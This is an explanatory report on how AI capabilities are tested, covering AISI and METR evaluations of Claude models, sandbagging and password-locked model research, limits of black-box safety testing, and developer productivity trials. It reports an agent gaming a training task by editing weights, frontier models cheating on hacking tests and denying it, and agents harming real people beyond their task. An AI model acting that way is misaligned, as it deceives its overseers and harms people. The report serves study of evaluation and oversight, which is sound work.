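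US AISI and UK AISI wrote that readers should not take the results as an indication of whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had tested a pre-release version for a short time and in a few areas. Their findings were preliminary, and judging the risk would require other information, such as who might misuse the model and what other protections were in place.

They also warned against using the tables to rank models, because staff had tuned the agents specifically for the two Claude snapshots and ignored differences in price. Favouring the new model is sensible when testing whether it is dangerously better than those already on sale, because it makes false reassurance less likely, but it makes the comparison unfair for a buyer choosing between Claude and GPT-4o. The official summary, which is all that many readers will have seen, nonetheless compares the October snapshot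 with "the best reference model" in several of its key findings, with only a brief note about margins of error.

### METR's comparison with people

METR measured how well the model could work on its own. It had skilled people attempt the same tasks and expressed the model's performance as the time per task they would need to match its score. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists a report on the June snapshot, dated October 30, 2024, and one on the October snapshot and o1, dated January 31, 2025. METR did both evaluations in partnership with the developers and accepted no payment.

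The June snapshot solved about 40% of 77 tasks, which matched people given about 35 minutes for each. METR reviewed the failures and judged that about 30% of them would be easy to fix. If all of those runs had succeeded, the score would have risen to about 58%. The true gain would presumably have been smaller, because some of the repaired runs would have failed later for another reason. Still, a score that simple fixes could raise by up to 18 points is a poor guide to the most that a model can do.

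The October snapshot matched people given about an hour. On the same tasks, METR got an early version of o1 to about two hours, but only after building a scaffold tailored to it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's later and larger study, explains that o1 and o1-preview both struggled to use tools and to respond to the results of their actions, so METR gave them a different scaffold from the basic one it used for most models. The two-hour figure is good evidence of what o1 could do with a suitable scaffold, but weaker evidence that o1 was twice as capable as Claude, because nobody knows how much Claude would have gained from a scaffold tailored to it.

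A figure like "an hour" is also easy to misread because it is an average over many tasks. In the later study, Kwa and colleagues found that the October snapshot completed some tasks that take people more than four hours. Yet it could not reliably do everything that takes people an hour. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded half the time on tasks that take people 59 minutes, but four times in five only on tasks that take about 15 minutes.

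The figure also depends on who was timed. Most of the people METR timed were skilled contractors with an average of about five years' experience, but they were new to each task. When METR compared contractors with the regular maintainers of its own software on a small set of repairs, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. If that ratio held elsewhere, an hour of a contractor's work might take somebody who knew the project between three and twelve minutes. Kwa and colleagues also found wide margins of error for individual models, and they trusted the trend across models more than any single model's figure.

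### Research tasks and the choice of graph

METR also had a second, smaller set of tasks that imitate the work of AI researchers. In one, the agent must speed up a calculation by writing special code for a graphics processor. In another, it must build a language model without using division or exponentiation, so a memorised textbook solution won't work. For comparison, METR collected about 44 working days of attempts by human experts.

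In a talk, *METR Updates & Research Directions*, METR's Beth Barnes presented the results in two ways. The first was a graph she said she would use to make the audience "as non-scared as possible", which compared the June snapshot with some of the better human experts. The experts started slowly but kept improving over the hours and reached much higher scores, while the model levelled off even when given more time.

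Her second graph, which she said she would use to frighten people, showed the October snapshot's results when METR split the eight hours of computing time into 30-minute attempts and kept the best result. This change improved performance a lot, and it helped the October snapshot more than the June one. Without it, the two snapshots' results were not very different, so much of the apparent progress between them depended on how METR divided the computing time.

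The right arrangement depends on the purpose. Keeping the best of many attempts works when there is a clear score for choosing among them and a failed attempt does no harm. That suits a researcher trying to make a program run faster, but usually not an agent running part of a company, which may have no score to go by and whose mistakes have consequences. Barnes was still undecided about how far the method reflected real work, and noted that most tasks are not so easy to restart. But she expected that developers could train models to do in a single attempt what then took the best of several, at least on tasks with a clear score.

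One run described in the talk shows that an apparent success can be misleading. An AI agent was asked to produce a trained model efficiently, but it skipped the training and slightly altered the weights of an existing model. The result matched the required performance but was not what METR had wanted. Reading the record of the run revealed the shortcut, which would not have been clear from the score alone.

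METR stated that it could not put robust bounds on either snapshot's capabilities. An audience member asked Barnes how she could be confident that weak elicitation was not the only reason a model had stayed below a danger threshold. She replied, "Basically we can't." METR could fix causes of poor performance that were obvious from a transcript, such as a refusal or an answer submitted far too early. But Barnes did not think it could imitate what a research team might achieve with months of fine-tuning or one very good idea.

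### The complaint about shallow access

Criticism of the early tests began on the day of the June release. Anthropic wrote in its addendum that UK AISI had tested a nearly final version of the model and shared its results with US AISI, and that METR had made an initial exploration, but it did not describe what access they had received. In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post written that day, Stein-Perlman (2024) inferred that UK AISI had been given only "maximally shallow access", reasoning that Anthropic would have mentioned anything better.

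This is partly an argument from silence, but some evidence supported it. The addendum described the techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal to Anthropic. Stein-Perlman pointed out that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. He granted that shallow testing was better than none, but he worried that testers with little time and an ordinary version of the model might fail to bring out a dangerous ability that users, with much more time and better methods, would later discover.

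The joint report on the October snapshot supports his point about time but is less clear about access. Both institutes conceded that users would probably find better techniques. According to an appendix, however, US AISI had a "helpful-only" version of the snapshot, which does not refuse harmful requests and which Anthropic did not offer to the public. US AISI used it to grade the answers that jailbreaks had produced, since an ordinary model might have refused to read them. The report does not mention using it in the biology or hacking tests, where it would have answered the objection most directly.

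According to Barnes, METR worked with developers under non-disclosure agreements, got "some model access" and had no authority to warn people about a problem. She added that the companies were not always very cooperative, and that nobody should assume METR was monitoring all of them.

### Later tests of Claude models

UK AISI has since been renamed the AI Security Institute (still AISI), and its hacking tests have become far harder. In April 2026 it reported on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced that month. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges. These are two levels above the apprentice tasks, of which the October 2024 snapshot solved five out of 14.

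It also completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. In 2024, by contrast, doubling the number of messages had barely improved the October snapshot's performance. Testers who stop early are therefore more likely to underestimate a model now than they were then.

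Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves the equipment that controls industrial machinery. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking that equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer systems on the way there. This caution was justified one month later, when a newer version of Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The newer version's success does not settle whether the April version could have solved Cooling Tower with more attempts.

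AISI also shortened its estimate of how long AI's hacking capabilities take to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then progressed faster than even the second estimate. However, AISI's simulations are easier than many real targets. The two that Mythos Preview faced had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

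Better models have also made success harder to interpret. In July 2026, AISI found that all five leading models it checked had cheated on its hacking tasks, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A captured flag was fairly direct evidence of skill in 2024, but by 2026 testers had to find out how the model got it.

Tests can now do harm. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident that summer in which AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task required. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. It announced on October 1 that it could resume most of its work.

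During the pause, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Even a government institute with its own experts and private tasks can therefore fail to test a leading model before release if the developer does not submit it.

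Where companies do cooperate, the access can be much better than it was in 2024. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) covers the institute's hardest simulation so far, a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two models solved it in every completed run. AISI tested them with their hacking safeguards disabled, the kind of access Stein-Perlman had asked for. It expects to test other companies' models too.

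METR has continued to evaluate Claude models before release, most recently Claude Opus 5.5, whose results it summarised on September 22, 2026. METR's *Updates* also lists work that required more than an API key. For example, one staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

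## How much a failed test proves

One sound success is enough to show that a model can do a task, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a different prompt, different tools or a larger budget.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, explain why a failed test proves less than a successful one by distinguishing between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. A reasonable prompt does not supply the capability itself. For example, it can ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. Finding one such prompt proves that a model possesses a capability, but proving that it doesn't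 would require ruling out every reasonable prompt, and nobody can list them all.

A single success doesn't show how reliably a model can repeat it. TAU-bench tests how a model handles simulated customers, and the results Anthropic reported in October 2024 included the share of cases solved in every one of k attempts. The October snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 69.2% of the retail cases in one attempt. If every case had that same chance of being solved, the model would solve only about 5% of them eight times in a row, but if it always solved some cases and never solved the others, it would still solve 69.2%.

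### The same model under other conditions

OSWorld tests ordinary computer work with 369 tasks, such as managing files, editing spreadsheets and moving information between programs. People complete about 72% of them. In Anthropic's standard run, the October snapshot was given only screenshots and 15 steps per task, and it completed 14.9%. Anthropic then optimised the prompt and raised the limit to 50 steps, and the score rose to 22%.

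The 95% confidence intervals for the two scores, 11.3 to 18.5% and 17.8 to 26.2%, overlap slightly. The gain is still about two and a half standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But Anthropic changed the prompt and the step limit together, so readers cannot tell how much each contributed. Success with professional software rose from 24.5% to 40.8%, while success on tasks involving the operating system fell from 54.2% to 41.7%. Judging from the margins of error, the operating-system category had about 24 tasks, so the fall amounts to three tasks and may be due to chance.

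About six months later, outsiders got much better results from the same snapshot. *Agent S2* (Agashe, Wong and colleagues, 2025) presents a scaffold in which Claude breaks a task into smaller goals, revises the list after finishing each one, and describes in words where to click. Specialised tools then find that place on the screen.

| Set-up with the October snapshot | 15 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
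| Anthropic's computer use | 14.9% | 22.0% |
| Agent S2 | 24.5% | 33.7% |

With 15 steps, the new scaffold did slightly better than Anthropic's set-up had done with 50. Claude was not solely responsible, because one of the specialised tools was another AI model, UI-TARS-72B-DPO. That model scored 24.6% by itself with 50 steps, compared with 33.7% for the combination. Claude's contribution mattered too, since the same scaffold scored 26.6% with GPT-4o instead of Claude.

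Scores moved even further on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 14% of a set of 100 puzzles when given a plain prompt. The best entry on the same public leaderboard, by Jeremy Berman, solved 53.6%. According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), it was an evolutionary search that also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though possibly a different snapshot.

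Ryan Greenblatt's entry shows how such a search can help. He had GPT-4o write thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the example pairs, and had the model debug the most promising ones. GPT-4o solved 5% of the puzzles with a plain prompt and 43% with this method. Chollet and colleagues concluded that a score describes an approach at a particular computing budget, since a search can always do better with more computing. Newer models need less help of this kind. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on the original ARC-AGI in December 2025.

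### Abilities that researchers hid themselves

Failed attempts alone cannot show whether a model lacks an ability or has it but hasn't displayed it. Researchers can remove this doubt by hiding a known ability in a model and then trying to recover it.

Greenblatt and colleagues did this with "password-locked" models:

1. They chose a capable model and a much weaker one.
2. They trained the capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate the weaker model when it did not.
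3. They tried to recover the good answers without the password, and compared the result with the model's score when it had the password.

The main experiments used 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, 3,726 pieces of faulty code for the model to criticise, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Most of the locked models had about seven billion weights, and the models they imitated were often much smaller.

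On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer is a single letter, which gives the model little to learn from and is easy to memorise. Training on one kind of problem usually unlocked other kinds too, even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords.

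Poor examples from Llama-7B, a weaker model, were less effective, and the locked model often stayed well below its true level however many it saw. In its earlier safety tests of Claude 3, Anthropic had fine-tuned the model on answers from a previous Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues thought their result weakened the conclusions one could draw from such tests.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which requires only a way to grade the model's own attempts, not examples of good answers. In one version, the model produced 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and they trained it on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the skill in programming and criticism. It worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to learn from.

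*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared several methods for recovering hidden abilities in models. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception*, prompting alone recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from a "circuit-broken" model, whose training diverts its internal computations away from the hidden ability. Hofstätter and colleagues also reported that steering those computations failed.

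Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, overturned part of that verdict. Earlier steering had added a fixed push to the model's internal activity, which one can write as a list of numbers h. Le and colleagues found a direction v that separates the locked state from the unlocked one, and set the activity along it to the value t* that it has when the model answers properly:

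$$h \;\mapsto\; h - (h^{\top}v)\,v + t^{*}v.$$

The conclusion that steering does not work had rested on failed attempts, and a different way of steering changed it. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, this method recovered 94 to 101% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning. It also recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on two of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but only 44% on a third.

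In one model, accuracy stayed at the locked level until the setting had moved about 61% of the way towards its unlocked value, then jumped. A tester who moved it halfway would have seen no improvement and might well have given up. The method failed on circuit-broken models. It also needs access to the model's internal computations, and examples of both the locked and unlocked states to find the direction.

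These experiments may make recovery look easier than it is in practice. Greenblatt and colleagues warned that the abilities they hid were unusually easy to recover, because they had just trained the models to perform well on the same tasks. In a small experiment with models that were locked from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as much data.

Fine-tuning can mislead in the other direction by teaching a model something new. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) treats the difference between uncovering an ability and teaching one as essential for testing capabilities. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, propose a way to separate the two for behaviours. They train only a random fraction p of the adjustable numbers, and compare how strongly the behaviour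 appears with how strongly it appears after unrestricted training:

$$R = \frac{\text{score after training a fraction } p}{\text{score after training all}}.$$

If the behaviour was already present, the limited training should bring it out. Kane and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. The model showed no sign of this on their ordinary test prompts, though a large automated search by other researchers had found prompts that trigger it. With 5% of the numbers trained, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours the search had not found. The method measures tendencies more than skills, and Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

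### The arithmetic of repeated failure

Suppose a model has a fixed chance p of succeeding at a task, and a tester sees n independent failures in a row. The probability of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A hundred failures with no successes are consistent with a success rate of up to about 3%, and a thousand with a rate of up to about 0.3%. This approximation is slightly too high when there are few trials. For ten failures it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

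In US AISI's hacking test, the October snapshot failed all ten attempts at each of the 16 challenges that had taken people longest. On any one of those challenges, its true success rate could have been as high as 26%. At that rate, ten more attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

Counting all 160 failures separately would exaggerate the evidence, because ten attempts at one challenge show little about whether the model can solve another. Counting the 16 challenges is safer. If they are a fair sample of hard challenges, the model might still be able to solve up to about 17% of such challenges within ten attempts.

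A limit found by testing holds only for the conditions of the test. If a model fails a task a thousand times when allowed 15 steps per run, the tester has good evidence about 15-step runs but hardly any about what the model would do with 50 steps and a better scaffold.

Failures also mislead when the test leaves out the inputs that matter. Suppose a model behaves differently in one revealing situation, which makes up 1 in 10,000 inputs. The probability that 1,000 random tests all miss it is

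$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000} \approx 0.905,$$

or about 90%. The tester would need about 30,000 random tests for a 95% chance of meeting the situation even once. A service that answers a million such requests a day would meet it about a hundred times daily.

### What the formal results prove

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, extends this reasoning from the chance of missing a situation to the error that follows. Imagine two models. One is always safe, and the other behaves identically except in a "trigger" situation, where it does harm. Let ε be the trigger's share of the test inputs, δ its share of inputs in real use, L the difference in average harm between trigger and other inputs (on a scale from 0 to 1), and m the number of random tests. However cleverly a tester analyses the results, the expected error in estimating the harm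 in real use is, for at least one of the two models, no smaller than

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

The last factor is the probability that every test misses the trigger. When that happens, the tester sees the same evidence from both models and must make the same estimate for both. The true values differ by δL, so any estimate is wrong by at least δL/2 for one of the models. If both models are equally likely, the tester makes an error this large at least half the time, and multiplying the two halves gives the factor of one quarter.

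With 1,000 tests, ε = 1/10,000, δ = 1/10 and L = 1, the bound is about 0.023. The true rate of harm is either zero or 10%, and no method of estimating it can guarantee an average error below 2.3 percentage points.

A tester who chooses each question based on earlier answers can often do better than random sampling. Srivastava proves that this does not help if the triggers are scattered without a pattern, because m questions then find one with probability at most mε. But such triggers are also expected to be just as rare in real use, so the guaranteed error is tiny, at most a quarter of εL. Srivastava uses cryptography to construct triggers that are common in use but still hidden from a clever tester, assuming that somebody in the outside world has a secret key for producing them and that the tester has no way to produce them.

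*What Lies Beyond Perception* examines what an evaluator can tell apart. Its example is a judge who reads a worked solution but checks only the final digit. Two models can give this judge the same answers even if only one of them can tell whether the reasoning is valid, and the judge then cannot distinguish them. A third model misreads every 8 as a 3. It has to treat the two digits alike, so it will fail on one of them if the judge tests both.

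A model can pass the test only if it can draw the distinction being tested, so a pass gives a lower bound on what the model can tell apart. A model may fail even though it can draw the distinction, so a failure shows that the ability is missing only if the model cooperates, which in this theory means that it passes whenever it can. Without that assumption, no amount of behavioural evidence gives an upper bound.

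The proof also assumes that the judge tests every case, that the model has no memory between questions, and that the same input always gets the same reply. A model that answers randomly can pass by luck, but its chance of passing both halves of a pair it cannot tell apart is at most one in four, and repeating the test soon makes that chance negligible. The theory covers only the ability to tell inputs apart, which a task may require but which is not enough to complete the task.

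### How well the assumptions fit real models

Some behaviours do appear only in unusual contexts, such as Qwen's false claims about running code. Google's Gemma3-27b-it gives apparently distressed replies only after several turns of conversation, so a tester who asked it single questions would miss them.

The assumption that a model's behavior reveals nothing outside its triggers fits real models less well. Srivastava concedes that the worst-case models in the proofs may not resemble typical trained ones. Neural networks tend to apply what they learn in one situation to similar ones, as Greenblatt and colleagues saw when training on one subject unlocked others. Testers can therefore try prompts similar to one that produced a suspicious answer and expect to learn something, which would be impossible if triggers were scattered at random.

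Hidden behaviour can still be hard to detect by prompting. Kane and colleagues trained five small models to misbehave only when told that nobody was reviewing their answers, and five comparison models without this behaviour. Ten kinds of prompt attack elicited bad behaviour from both groups at indistinguishable rates. Because the researchers deliberately trained the behaviour into the models, the study shows that such concealment is possible but not how common it is.

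Cooperation is the hardest assumption to judge. Researchers have found that some models underperform on purpose or behave differently when they recognise a test, so testers cannot simply assume cooperation. But the formal definition is so strict that ordinary mistakes also violate it, such as when a model fails a test it could have passed because it submits its answer too early or in the wrong format. The 2024 testers saw such mistakes, which require no intention to hide ability. For the 2024 snapshots, the need for cooperation is therefore largely the familiar problem of elicitation, or getting a model to show what it can do.

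### Practical upper bounds

The theorems rule out certainty in the worst case, but most decisions don't require it. A company deciding whether to release a model wants to know whether people with a given kind of access and budget are likely to get past a dangerous level before the next round of tests. Failed tests can support the claim that this is unlikely if the testers tried hard enough and left a safety margin.

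METR published draft guidance on how to do this. It asks testers to look for failures that would be easy to fix, correct them during the test, and allow for any they have missed. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month. METR also measured how much improvements made after training had helped earlier agents, so that testers could roughly estimate what further work might add. It acknowledged that the method can err in either direction, because testers may miss a weakness that is easy to fix or mistake a real limitation for a temporary fault.

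The size of the margin is hard to choose. On OSWorld, the Agent S2 scaffold raised the October snapshot's score by about half, from 22%, the best Anthropic had published, to 33.7%. On ARC-AGI, search nearly quadrupled the score from a plain prompt. A tester who had allowed for a gain of one half would have been almost right on OSWorld but far too low on ARC-AGI. The gains differ partly because a program can check each guess against a puzzle's examples, so extra attempts cost only money, while an agent on a real computer may not get a second try. METR's tailored scaffold for o1 is a reminder that the margin also depends on the model.

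Fine-tuning can make an upper bound on a model's ability much more convincing. If a model still fails after training on many good examples, it is less likely to have a hidden ability that a clever prompt would reveal. Outsiders can run this test on a closed model only if its developer allows it, as OpenAI does by offering fine-tuning through an API. The test also depends on good examples, and testers may have none for tasks that no person can do well, where a model's hidden ability would matter most.

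Fine-tuning may also teach the model the skill, but a tester worried about danger can accept that error, because it leads to more caution.

The October snapshot failed three hacking tasks even with help from UK AISI's specialists, so it is reasonable to conclude that someone with less expertise and a similar budget would also have failed those tasks with that model.

Any upper bound on a model's ability inferred from a failed test has to specify the budget. Chollet and colleagues estimated that a method like Greenblatt's could reach 85% on ARC-AGI if it wrote, tested and debugged about 100 million programs per puzzle, at a cost of millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. A government could have afforded that in 2024, though a hobbyist could not, and computing has become much cheaper since.

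## User trials and results anyone can check

In a benchmark or a hacking test, the model works alone and a grader marks the result. Most people who pay for a model work alongside it and want to know whether it helps them get more done, which only a trial with human users can measure.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

The best-known trial involving Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from METR. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. The trial ran from February to June 2025:

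1. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug reports and requests for new features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI.
2. A simulated coin toss decided, task by task, whether the developer could use AI.
3. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. They mainly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
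4. Developers finished the work to their project's usual standard and reported how long it had taken, including any changes that a reviewer had asked for.

Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or completed pieces of work, which AI can increase without making anyone more productive. METR avoided this problem by fixing the tasks before the coin toss. Its measure was the change in average time,

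$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1.$$

Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The raw averages showed a 34% slowdown with AI allowed, but those tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own estimates. After Becker and colleagues adjusted for this, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers thought it had taken about 80. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

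METR (2026) later gave the 95% confidence interval as 2% to 39% longer. That interval only just excludes zero, so the evidence that AI slowed these developers down is modest. The evidence against the 20% saving is much stronger, because that figure is about four standard errors from the measured result.

Screen recordings show that when developers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more on writing prompts, waiting for replies and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' over-optimism about AI and their deep knowledge of their own projects. Much of that knowledge was unwritten. One developer explained that the program needed a specific line to keep working with older data, and that the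 model lacked this information.

Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing the result to most programmers, other kinds of work or later models. They also thought the same models might have sped the developers up with better prompts, a better scaffold or fine-tuning on the project. The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers already knew well. One developer who was using Git hooks for the first time estimated that the job would have taken three more hours without AI. The models that slowed these experts might therefore have helped newcomers to the projects.

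### One number for four things

A benchmark shows whether a model can do a task, but an employer deciding whether to buy an AI tool also needs to know how much difference it makes to people who could already do the task. METR's trial measured that difference, and it counted the time people spent on prompts, on checking and on suggestions they threw away.

But the 19% slowdown is the result for Claude models, Cursor, these developers and these projects together. The trial randomized only whether AI was allowed, not the choice between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 or between Cursor and another editor, so it cannot show how much of the slowdown came from the model.

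Researchers could separate these influences by randomising them too, but they would need many more tasks. If METR had split the 136 tasks with AI evenly between the two Claude models, the standard error of the difference between the models would have been roughly 13 percentage points. Only a gap of about 25 points or more would have been distinguishable from chance.

### Code that passes its tests

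Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on programming benchmarks but didn't save time in the trial, which was puzzling. To investigate, METR gave an agent running that model 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The agent's code passed the projects' own tests in 38% of runs.

METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the project without changes. Four had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests for the new code, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of these four, about a third of the time that the original programmers had spent on such tasks. That could save a useful amount of time, but the developer would first have to find out which submissions were nearly right. METR's own staff made the estimates, which it called very rough.

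In a larger study, METR (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, review AI-written fixes for 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The fixes came from five models, including the June snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and nearly all had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each fix.

Maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore measured the models against that 68% instead of 100%. Even so, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests, and the models' scores fell by an average of 24 percentage points. The 68% has a standard error of about seven points, which METR's margins of error leave out. The June snapshot contributed only 30 passing fixes, too few to estimate its acceptance rate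 precisely.

OpenAI's audit had found tests in this benchmark that were too strict, but here they were too lenient. METR did not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The agents had only one attempt, while a human contributor normally gets reviewer comments and tries again. Better prompts might well have resolved many of the style complaints.

### The trial that developers did not want to join

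METR started a second trial in August 2025, when programmers were moving to agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial.

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
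| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR does not trust the new figures. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30 to 50% said they held back tasks they were unwilling to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Some developers ran several agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken.

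Most of this probably makes AI's measured benefit too small, since the missing people and tasks are those with the most to gain. METR thinks it likely that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. It is considering shorter, more intensive trials, and trials in which each developer works either entirely with AI or entirely without it. The second design would stop developers from holding back tasks, though even more developers might refuse to join.

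Surveys are easier to run than trials, but the first trial shows how unreliable people's answers can be. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The earlier date falls in the middle of the first trial, whose developers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. The survey asked about value rather than speed, and the respondents may have been right about their own work. Still, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects that its earlier finding influenced them.

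### Usage records

AI companies have records of far more work than any trial could include. Anthropic publishes totals from its records in the Economic Index, a series that began with Handa and colleagues' study of Claude.ai conversations. According to the blog Moser Research, the January 2026 edition classed 52% of use as augmentation, where a person works through a task with the model, and 45% as automation, where the person hands the task over.

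Such figures show what people choose to use a model for, which a benchmark cannot show because its designers pick the tasks. In METR's trial, developers listed their own tasks, but random assignment determined when they could use AI. The usage figures do not show whether the work was good. If somebody has Claude write a report and then deletes it, the conversation still looks like automation. Continued use also does not prove that a tool saves time. Developers in METR's first trial kept using AI although it slowed them down, and some said it made the work less of an effort.

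Only Anthropic holds the conversations, so outsiders cannot re-sort a sample to check how often Claude put one in the wrong category. But they can count the commits (saved changes to code) labelled as AI work in public projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. METR mentions an estimate that Claude Code wrote about 4% of GitHub commits in early 2026. Counting labelled public commits misses private code and unlabelled AI work, and a commit may be anything from a corrected typo to a new program.

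### Answers that prove themselves

Sometimes people can check whether a model's output is correct from the output alone, without access to the model's weights or records. Two results from late 2026 are good examples, though both came from internal Claude models that the public cannot use.

The first concerns elliptic-curve cryptography, a common way of securing internet traffic. The curves in a US standard adopted in 2000 depend on "seed" numbers the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation, and some people suspected it had picked them to create a secret weakness. People trying to trace the seeds had followed an NSA employee's recollection that the numbers came from a joke phrase. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that its model had found the real source, an ordinary random number generator started from the clock.

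Anyone can test such an answer by running the generator and comparing its output with the published seeds, which are too long to match by chance. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had announced a bounty for the solution three years earlier, reported in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (October 2026) that he had reproduced the result. Anthropic also stated that the model had needed less than half an hour, which Valsorda's check does not confirm.

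The second result is a counterexample in pure mathematics. The invariant subspace problem concerns bounded linear operators, which are well-behaved transformations, on a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space. A subspace M is invariant under an operator T if T never moves a point of M out of M:

$$T(M) \subseteq M.$$

Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every such operator has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point alone and the whole space. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator without one. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, on the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), a formal version of the proof passed computer proof checkers, which verify that every step follows from the ones before. People still have to confirm that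 the formal statement matches the original problem, but they can do that without knowing anything about the model.

Both results set lower bounds that avoid many of the doubts about benchmark scores. A badly written test cannot have inflated them, and the model had no answer key to memorise. But they don't show how many attempts were made. A model that succeeds in only one attempt in a hundred has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts, and a model that succeeds half the time has an even better chance with only five. The published proof would look the same in either case. Readers would need to know how many attempts Anthropic made, on how many problems and at what cost, and how much of the work its researchers did, none of which they can work out from the proof.

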